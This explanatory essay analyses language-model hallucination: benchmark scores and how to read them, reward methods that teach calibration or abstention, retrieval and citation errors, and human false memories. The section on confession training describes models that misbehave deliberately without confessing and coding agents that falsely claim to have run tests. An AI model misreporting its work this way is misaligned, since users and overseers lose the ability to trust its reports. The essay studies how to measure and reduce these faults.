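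Grok 4.20, from xAI, had a much lower hallucination rate, 22%, and a later version reached 17%. But Grok 4.20 also answered far fewer questions correctly. It missed the top three on the index in April 2026, when third place required 20 points. With a 22% hallucination rate, an accuracy above about 35% would have put it in the top three, so its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's. Its low hallucination rate shows that it often abstained when it lacked the answer, but the rate doesn't measure how many correct answers it withheld.

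### The newest models

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

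Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score (the new name for the index) of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Opus 5.5 reaches 66% in a slightly lower reasoning setting. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%.

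From these figures one can again work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model (version 1.1) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49 | about 2 | about half | 4% |

The limit for Argon follows from its absence from the top three on net score. (The result for Fable also includes some questions that Anthropic's safety filters may have passed to another model.)

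Carbon's result is remarkable by the standards of a year earlier. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable. The questions were hard enough that Carbon left more than a third of them without a full answer.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a press article, describes Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions" and calls this the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard gives Carbon 11%. The 4.2% probably belongs to Argon, whose published rate of 4% could be 4.2% rounded. It is unlikely to be the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, which the published figures put between 4.3% and 4.8%, but the numbers are close enough that a mix-up of denominators is possible. Voss dates the number to an update on 7 November, so a later revision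 of the leaderboard might also explain the discrepancy.

Voss also cites the Stanford AI Index as finding that Grok hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The 22% is a share of the questions that Grok failed to answer correctly, so Grok must have hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions. This kind of error makes a hallucination rate sound like the chance that any given answer is false.

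These numbers don't measure how often a chatbot invents something in everyday use, because most people don't ask about things like the heating value of coal coke, and the company removes questions once models find them easy. The results are better suited to comparing models, and they seem fairly robust for that purpose. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 at its launch, so the models had apparently gained nothing from the publication of some questions. But when a model gives only two wrong answers in 100, a few faulty reference answers or grading mistakes could make up a large part of its errors, so small differences between the best models mean little.

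### Does a lower rate mean more knowledge or more silence?

A low hallucination rate alone proves very little. In September 2026, the lowest rate Jackson and colleagues listed for the old version of the test was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. It must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. A model that small can't know much about 42 specialised subjects, so it presumably declined almost the whole test.

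Comparing models with similar accuracy gives better evidence of whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered 49% wrongly and Grok 4 only 39%. GPT-5 therefore guessed more often when it didn't have the right answer.

Google's models provide a clearer case. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, as The Decoder reported, so it answered about 41% of the questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and answered only about 22% wrongly. Suppose that Google had simply made the model abstain more often, at random. To go from 94 answers per 100 questions to 77, it would have dropped right and wrong answers alike and kept about 43 right and 34 wrong. In fact it gave 55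 right answers and 22 wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 |
| The same model abstaining more often at random | 43 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so new knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Artificial Analysis later listed accuracy as 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. The older model must have given wrong answers to nearly all the questions that the newer one didn't answer.

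The same thing happened at OpenAI on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its maximum reasoning effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If neither model had had usable information about which of its answers were guesses, Astra's extra abstentions should have replaced many correct answers.

These comparisons support the view that hallucination is a shortfall. They meet the condition that as a model abstains more, it should get a larger share of its attempted answers right. But Astra and Sol are different models, as are the two Geminis, so nobody outside the companies can tell which change in training was responsible for the difference. A model can also improve its score by learning that certain kinds of question are usually hard. For example, it may abstain whenever someone asks for a figure to one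 decimal place, whether or not it has learned that figure. That would spare users many false answers, but it's a cruder ability than recognizing which answers it has learned.

The rate also does not fall automatically as models improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Its hallucination rate was 14 percentage points higher, at 50%, while its index was 7 points higher. Both could rise only if it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 had earlier taken the lead with an index of 40 and a middling hallucination rate of 55%. Its advantage came mainly from accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy on the test is strongly linked to size among models whose size is public. This suggests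 that developers can raise accuracy by building larger models, while a model's willingness to hold back when uncertain seems to depend more on what developers reward.

Developers' own figures can hide this difference. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test. On AA-Omniscience, however, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. The newer model could answer more questions correctly, so it had fewer occasions to guess, but when it lacked an answer, it was just as likely to make one up.

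### What abstaining costs

Abstaining also means giving fewer right answers, so how often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For every 100 questions on version 1.1, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is clearly the better model if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and Fable is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much. A wrong guess does almost no harm to someone trying to find the name of a half-remembered film, who will recognise it on sight, but it could do a great deal of harm when a pharmacist is checking a dose.

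Argon is more cautious still. It made two or three fewer errors than Carbon per 100 questions but gave at least ten fewer right answers. To prefer it on these results, a user would have to consider one wrong answer worse than the loss of about four right ones. That is reasonable for the pharmacist and absurd for most casual questions. (Part of the gap may reflect what the two models know. The results don't show how many of Argon's missing answers it could have given.)

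A single hallucination rate can't capture this trade-off, and it sometimes gets worse when a model improves. The invented model from earlier answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Suppose it learns to answer five of those ten correctly and makes no new mistakes. Its hallucination rate rises from 30/40 (75%) to 30/35 (86%), because the five questions are no longer in the denominator. Its net score rises from 30 to 35, as it should.

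This oddity affects a widely followed ranking. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in it and the absence of hallucination, meaning 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. The invented model's contribution was

10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.25 = 7.25 points.

After it learns the five answers, its contribution is

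10 × 0.65 + 5 × 0.14 = 7.2 points.

The model has become strictly better but scores slightly worse. Still, the ranking partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a penalty for guessing in the leaderboards that developers already care about, because a model that guesses on every question gets none of the 5%.

### The rise in errors with o3

In April 2025 hallucination seemed to be getting worse. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer, and had published their results on PersonQA, a closed-book test about public figures, in its system card. The older model o1 had hallucinated on 16% of the questions, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Many people had expected reasoning to reduce hallucination, and some commentators took the figures as a sign that the whole approach had begun to fail.

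The accuracy figures from the same document help explain the result. OpenAI reported 59% for o3 and 47% for o1, so o3 was right more often as well as wrong more often. The company attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. That fits well with the theory that scoring encourages guessing. OpenAI had trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, guessing raises the expected reward in training just as it raises the expected score on a test. The explanation fits o4-mini less neatly. Its accuracy was only 36%, and because it is a small model, it had more gaps in its knowledge to fill by guessing.

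OpenAI's next small reasoning model behaved very differently. In its 2025 article on why models hallucinate, the company compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one undisputed answer each, which OpenAI had written to be hard for models at the time. These are again self-reported figures:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
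| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. If it had abstained at random, it would have kept only about 12 of the 24 right answers, so it was evidently fairly good at withholding wrong answers. OpenAI published the comparison largely to show that o4-mini would still rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. Even the newer model was wrong slightly more often than right when it answered.

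OpenAI's largest models took longer to change. On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in 2025. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% in April 2026, which Artificial Analysis described as a modest improvement on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 92%. The rate finally dropped to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For more than a year, the company's flagship models had learned more facts but remained almost as likely to guess. The o3 results were part of a long phase in which accuracy improved much faster than guessing declined, and the drop with Astra shows that this problem isn't permanent in reasoning models.

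### Rewarding accurate confidence

Companies rarely disclose how they trained a model to abstain. Academic experiments are smaller but easier to interpret, because researchers can start from one model, change only the reward and compare the results.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence after each answer and included that number in the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In ordinary training, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. RLCR subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the model states a confidence of q, the reward is

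- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and
- −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims complete certainty, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, which is the highest average any stated confidence can give. In general, an honest model with a probability p of being right earns p² on average. The model therefore gains by stating its real confidence, and it also gains by finding a better answer, since raising p from 60% to 80% raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.64. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage better answers, because a model could earn the maximum by deliberately answering everything wrongly and stating a confidence of zero.

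The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. With the ordinary reward, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.37. With RLCR it was about 0.03, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. On other sets of questions, which were not used in training, the error was about 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with RLCR. The benefit carried over, but a gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which models were also much better at judging themselves on familiar types of question.

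A model trained with RLCR still answers every question, sometimes with an invented answer, but it marks doubtful answers with a low confidence score. A false answer with an honest confidence estimate of 20% is not a hallucination in the strict sense. The score helps only if the user reads it or a developer adds a rule that uses it, such as hiding every answer below 50%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the same scoring as AA-Omniscience. The training method generates several replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model is asked for an obscure birthday and its eight replies are seven wrong dates and one "I don't know". Under the ordinary reward, all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the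 new reward, "I don't know" scores highest, so training makes it more likely. If one of the eight replies is the right date, that reply scores higher still, so the method doesn't favour abstention when the model has a chance of answering correctly.

The researchers report that, across four sets of factual questions, hallucinations fell by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a truthfulness score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose by 21.1%. If both numbers are percentage points, the model must have lost about eight right answers per 100 questions, since the score would otherwise have risen by 28.9. That is a larger loss than gpt-5-thinking-mini appears to have had on SimpleQA. The improvement held for models from different families, with and without documents to consult. But results on factual questions can't show whether a model that has learned to say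 "I don't know" about a birthday will also admit that it hasn't run a programmer's tests.

### Training a model to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a method that also applies to this last kind of falsehood. They had a version of GPT-5 answer as usual, then asked it for a confession, a second text reporting whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A separate judge rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowered the reward for the original answer, which removed the incentive to lie about that answer.

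In an honest confession, a coding agent that had falsely claimed to run tests would admit that it hadn't run them, and a model that had guessed a date when asked about an obscure person would admit that it had guessed. The researchers tested the model on hallucination and on several kinds of deliberate misbehaviour that the confession training had not covered. When the model had done something wrong, it often admitted it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

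The 4.4% can make confession look more reliable than it is, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A model that hides a fault in 4.4% of all cases conceals nearly half of its faults if it misbehaves in 10% of cases, but fewer than one in ten if it misbehaves in 50%. The figure is also an average across different kinds of fault, so it provides little evidence about hallucination, where confessing is harder. An agent that didn't run a test can look back at its log and see that the test is missing. A wrong date leaves no such record, so the model can confess to having guessed only if it still has some other sign that it was guessing.

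Confession doesn't reduce the number of false answers either. It warns users after the answer, and someone has to ask for it. But the model should lose few correct answers, since the original answer is rewarded as before. Unlike abstention, confession still gives users the model's best guess, along with an admission that it is a guess.

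## Does access to search and documents remove the errors?

A model that admits it guessed a birthday still hasn't given the user the right date, but looking it up would provide it. Chatbots can now search the web, and companies connect models to their own manuals and case files. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Web search works very well for short factual questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 22% right from memory, while the larger GPT-5 Thinking reaches 95.1% with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The test has an estimated error rate of around 3%, so there is little room for improvement. The article also mentions a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate. That would be nearly true if people asked only for single facts that someone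 has put on a web page.

### From query to citation

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how many patients took part in a small trial of a sleeping pill and whether the pill worked. A chatbot with search answers in roughly six steps, and a false claim can enter at any of them.

1. The model decides whether to search. If the pill's name is familiar, it may answer from memory and get the number wrong.
2. It writes a query. A search for "trial showing that the pill improves sleep" will mostly find pages that agree.
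3. A search engine returns links with short extracts, and software fetches some of the pages. It may fetch a different trial of the same pill, or only the summary of the right one.
4. The software adds the text to the prompt, and the model processes it along with the question. It may confuse the number of people who applied with the number who took part.
5. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as always. The fetched text makes some continuations more probable, but nothing forces the model to keep to it. If most such trials last eight weeks, "over eight weeks" is a likely phrase even when the page gives no duration.
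6. It attaches links to its sentences. A link may lead to the wrong page, or to one that supports only half of the sentence.

Better search engines can reduce errors in the third step, but they can't do much about errors in the last three steps, where the model may already have the right page in its prompt.

### Three-turn conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one. The model being tested is instructed to cite its sources in the text.

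For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and picked five claims from each of the three answers in every conversation, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. A language model with web search looked for the source cited for each claim and compared the details of the citation, then checked whether the source supported the claim. Programming answers need a different check, because a function that appears nowhere on the web may be one the program defines itself. For these, the same model read the whole answer and flagged it if any installation step, import or function call was invented.

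Fan and colleagues list two models both with and without search. The numbers are hallucination rates in percent:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
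| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered it by over a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on law with search, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Both differences could be chance, but search clearly didn't help in either case as much as it did in medicine.

The 30% averages three shares of claims with one share of whole answers, so The Decoder's description of it as incorrect information "in nearly a third of all cases" is easy to misread. The chance that a cited answer contains at least one bad claim is presumably higher. If 30% of claims failed independently, 83% of five-claim answers (1 − 0.7^5) would contain at least one failure. If the failures were all in the same answers, the figure would be 30%. The real figure is presumably in between.

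The hallucination rate depends on whether the cited sources support the model's claims, not on whether the claims are true. The model can fail on a true claim by citing the wrong paper, and it can pass by accurately repeating an error from the page it cites. Under the judge's strict instructions for law, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation, and a claim with two parts fails if the source supports only one. Other rules favour the model. A claim doesn't count as a hallucination if the judge can't open the page, and neither does a statement that the model would need to check.

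The questions are deliberately hard, and the models date from late 2025. Newer models abstain much more often on closed-book tests, which may help here too. The comparisons within the table are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Real papers, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong and how often the source didn't support the claim. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

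The two kinds of error overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Without search, the two rates for Claude Opus 4.5 add up to more than 100%, which means many claims failed both checks. The share of claims that cite a real paper correctly but aren't supported by it is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference error rate. This assumes that a claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, which fits the published totals. For Claude Opus 4.5 without search, that share is 84.0 − 38.6 = 45.4% of all claims.

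| Research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported, as a share of claims with a right reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

Search removed most of the wrong references in both models. In GPT-5.2 Thinking, however, the share of claims that misreport a real paper stayed at 46% or 47%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on both counts. Its reference errors fell by 82% and its unsupported claims by 65%, though the unsupported claims fell more in percentage points. The Decoder writes that Claude's unsupported claims "fell much less" than its reference errors, but that description fits GPT-5.2 Thinking better.

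References are easier to fix because a page of search results already contains the title, names and link they need. Details such as the result of a paper's third experiment are usually only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. They think this probably explains the gap in performance. If so, Claude Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because its sources were easier to read.

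Better software would solve the PDF problem, but the problem only partly excuses the models. A model that has seen only a title and a summary can write that in its answer, and the judge would not have counted that as a hallucination. Many of the failed claims must come from answers that gave more detail than the model had a basis for. Others may be the judge's errors, because a judge that also found only the summary might reject a correct detail.

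### When the document is already in the prompt

Researchers can test reading separately from searching by handing the model the document. Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test of this kind, called grounding, next to a closed-book test and one with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores, where higher is better:

| | Closed-book | With search | Document supplied |
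|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The tests use different questions, so the difference between two scores in the same row isn't the exact benefit of search. Comparing the models within a column is safer. When the models answer from memory, the best and worst scores are 46 percentage points apart. With search the gap shrinks to 11 points, and with the document supplied it is under 8. A model with poor recall can make up most of its disadvantage by looking things up. But even with the document supplied, no model reaches 70%. Remembering more facts evidently does little to prevent the errors that remain, or Gemini 3 Pro, with its better recall, would be well ahead.

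Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often they hallucinate when they work from a text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when they have the relevant passage. The difficulty of the text seems to matter a good deal. Vectara later replaced its original documents because so many models scored near the top that it could no longer distinguish between them. A model that summarises a short news item faithfully may still make errors with a long contract.

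In a conversation, the documents a model reads include its own earlier answers. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, partly because models repeat their mistakes. GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers to the research questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. This is a mild version of the compounding that LeCun worries about. In programming the rates fell, apparently because users start with "build this" and end with "fix this function", which leaves less to invent.

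More thinking before answering didn't reliably reduce errors. On legal questions without search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims that failed fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell again to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% whatever the effort, although it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort and only 734 at low. The researchers suggest that longer answers create more opportunities for error. But more claims would raise the share that failed only if the additional claims were riskier than the rest, which is plausible if they are more detailed.

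### Knowing when to search

A model also has to detect when it needs to look something up. Developers can make it search every time, but that is slow and expensive, so they often let the model decide.

In a smaller, related experiment, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and some about real but obscure ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. The models were more likely to abstain on questions about invented things and tended to guess on those about obscure real ones.

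That matches what circuit tracing suggested about Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the features that stop the model from answering. Little-known artists, unlike made-up ones, leave some trace in the training text. If models use the same signal to decide whether to search, they will search least reliably on subjects they half know, which is where they most need to. Training can probably change this, since GPT-5.2 abstained much more often on obscure items when it reasoned first. A model that can recognise when to abstain could presumably use the same signal to start a search.

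### Chatbots as people use them

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to ordinary use. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For its first results, staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency from day to day, and political balance.

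Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation about the sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated rules or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

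A count of hallucinations can miss errors caused by outdated rules. If a chatbot accurately reports an outdated rule from a two-year-old government page, the claim has a real source that fully supports it. It would pass both checks in *HalluHard* and still mislead someone about their rights. The same is true of a rule that applies only in England, if the page doesn't mention that other parts of the UK have their own. To avoid these errors, which people also make with old leaflets, the model has to check whether the page is still valid and whom it covers.

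Full Fact's 22 questions can reveal a type of fault, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often chatbots go wrong in general. *HalluHard* and FACTS measure rates over a known number of claims or questions, but their questions are harder than most.

Judges have repeatedly found that lawyers cited cases a chatbot had made up. A list of such filings shows that the problem is real and has consequences, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers used AI for 1,000 briefs one year and 5% contained an invented case, then used it for 10,000 briefs the next year and 1% did. The yearly count would rise from 50 to 100 even though the error rate had fallen by 80%.

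Such a list also misses most of the errors that remain when a model can search. The other side's lawyer can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read the judgment to find out that a real case doesn't support the argument. If law resembles research in this respect, the number of invented cases could fall to nearly zero while lawyers kept misdescribing real ones in their filings.

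### Is search a workaround or part of intelligence?

Some researchers think that search wouldn't settle the question of general intelligence even if it worked better. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the co-authors. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, taken from a theory of human cognition, and assess each one separately so that a system can't hide a weak ability behind a strong one. They call such hiding a "capability contortion", and reliance on retrieval is one of their two main examples. (The other is stuffing a very long prompt with past material because the model has no long-term memory.)

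Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search conceals two weaknesses. First, a model can't reliably recall the vast amount of knowledge it absorbed in training, so it has to look up things it has in some sense already learned. Second, and more seriously in their view, it has no lasting memory of its own experience, where it could store what happened in last week's conversation and keep revising it. They concede that developers can also point retrieval at private documents, but object that this is still fetching facts from a database, which isn't a substitute for the integrated memory that learning requires.

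Well-educated adults also look things up. A doctor who checks a dose before prescribing isn't hiding a bad memory, and a historian couldn't do much history without archives. Schools and universities spend years teaching people when to consult a source, which ones to trust and how to read them. If the standard is the educated adult, it seems odd to exclude search and documents from the comparison.

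The reply is right about the person as a whole, but it doesn't show that Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to test recall by itself, since a psychologist testing someone's memory would also take the notebook away. It does cast doubt on their step from "this part is weak" to "the generality is an illusion". They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its worst component. But if a replacement part does the job in all conditions, the weak component no longer limits the engine, so "illusion" is fair only if the workaround sometimes fails.

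One way to find out is to test a model without search. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions this way, its claims failed the checks 84% of the time. An educated adult without access to sources would say "I'd have to look that up." The model's failure looks like the brittleness Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, although the test is somewhat unfair, because the instructions demanded citations that the model couldn't look up. A person given the same instructions might also make up citations. Still, the model could have declined, and it didn't do so often enough to keep the rate low.

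Models still misreport many sources when the right text is in the prompt, which is a problem for both sides. Bad recall therefore isn't the only fault, and search can't merely be covering it up. A model with a perfect memory for its training text could still claim that a trial lasted eight weeks when the source never gave its length. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 full marks for reading comprehension, but their example question asks how long a battery's warranty lasts, which has one answer in one place. GPT-5 does much worse when it has to write three paragraphs about a paper without adding anything to it.

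With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave correct references but claimed more than the source supported in about half of the cases. This is a problem for those who count looking things up as part of intelligence, because it counts only if one can accurately report what one found. Nobody would say that a research assistant with this record knew how to use a library, however quickly she found the books. Human authors also overstate their sources in print, more often than one might expect, but that is a separate question.

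Neither result makes hallucination a disqualifier. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.5 misreported about a quarter of its correctly cited sources, half as many as GPT-5.2 Thinking, and it may have done so largely by choosing pages it could read. A fault that varies this much with the choice of source looks like a matter of degree. It also looks like the same fault as the invented birthday, where the model lacks information and writes something likely instead of leaving a gap. Search reduces how often the model lacks information, but what it does in the remaining cases depends on whether it has learned to stop.

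A model's lack of memory of its past experience is a more serious objection to general intelligence, but it has little to do with hallucination. A person with severe amnesia may never make anything up, and a model with a complete record of its past conversations could still misquote them. Saved notes would let a model look up yesterday's correction, but they wouldn't by themselves make it better at reading the next paper the way ten years of reading papers makes a scientist better.

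## How do human errors and false memories compare?

Geoffrey Hinton claims that people confabulate exactly as language models do. To support this claim, psychologists would have to find healthy people who make up whole facts or events and believe them about as firmly as true ones.

### A word that wasn't on the list

Experimenters can produce one kind of false memory in a few minutes. When people hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", then write down all they remember, many include "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott reported in *Creating False Memories* (1995) that students wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. In a later recognition test, the students accepted the missing words about as often as words they had actually heard.

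The effect depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to have this effect. Some misled at least 60% of participants and others far fewer.

The usual explanation is that every word on the list brings "sleep" to mind, and the listener then mistakes having thought of it for having heard it. A model makes a similar error when it reports that a trial lasted eight weeks because most such trials do. But "sleep" is an excellent guess from the list, and hardly anyone remembers hearing an unrelated word like "carburettor". The experiment shows that healthy people can be confident about something that didn't happen, but they add only a very small detail.

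### Lost in a shopping centre

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tried to give adults a memory of an entire event that never happened. They sent 24 people four short stories about their childhood, all supposedly supplied by a relative. Three were true. In the fourth, which was made up, the participant got lost in a shopping mall or large store at about the age of five, cried, and found the family with the help of an elderly woman. The participants wrote down what they remembered and then had two interviews, a week or two apart, in which friendly interviewers pressed them for details. Seven people claimed in writing to remember at least part of the false event, and six (25%) still did in the interviews.

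Some people added details that nobody had suggested. In an earlier trial of the method, a 14-year-old called Chris remembered that the man who rescued him wore glasses and a blue flannel shirt. When the researchers told him which story was false, he had trouble believing them.

Most participants were less sure than Chris. Loftus and Pickrell had full ratings from five of the six people who accepted the false story. In the first interview, these five rated its clarity at 2.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for their true memories. When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 19 of the 24 participants correctly identified it, though some did so by elimination.

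Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and published their plan for the analysis in advance. By the researchers' own judgement, 15% of the participants had a full or partial false memory when they first wrote about the event, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. But only 14% said at the end that they remembered it. The rate depends a great deal on the measure:

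| Measure | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| The researchers judged that they had a full or partial false memory | 35% |
| They said they remembered the event | 14% |
| They said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened | 52% |
| They failed to pick it out as the false story | 15% |

*Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis of the transcripts, counted how many of six suggested details each person recalled. People with supposed false memories recalled fewer than two on average. A fifth of the people with "full" memories didn't recall being lost. Around half may have been describing something real, such as getting lost in a different shop. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) reports that using a stricter definition and excluding these possible true memories lowers the false memory rate from 35% to 4%.

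Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, reply that people construct memories from whatever they have, so a false memory will normally contain remnants of true ones. This is a reasonable objection to the 4%, but it doesn't show that the 35% is right. Szojka and colleagues point out that both research teams had trouble agreeing among themselves on how to classify the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis.

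Even by the lowest figure, a few healthy people remember an event that a researcher made up. But they did so only after hearing a ready-made story, supposedly confirmed by a trusted relative, and being questioned about it repeatedly. The closest equivalent for a model is a question with a false premise, such as a request to describe the feathers of cats. A model can also invent a person's birthday without being misled in this way.

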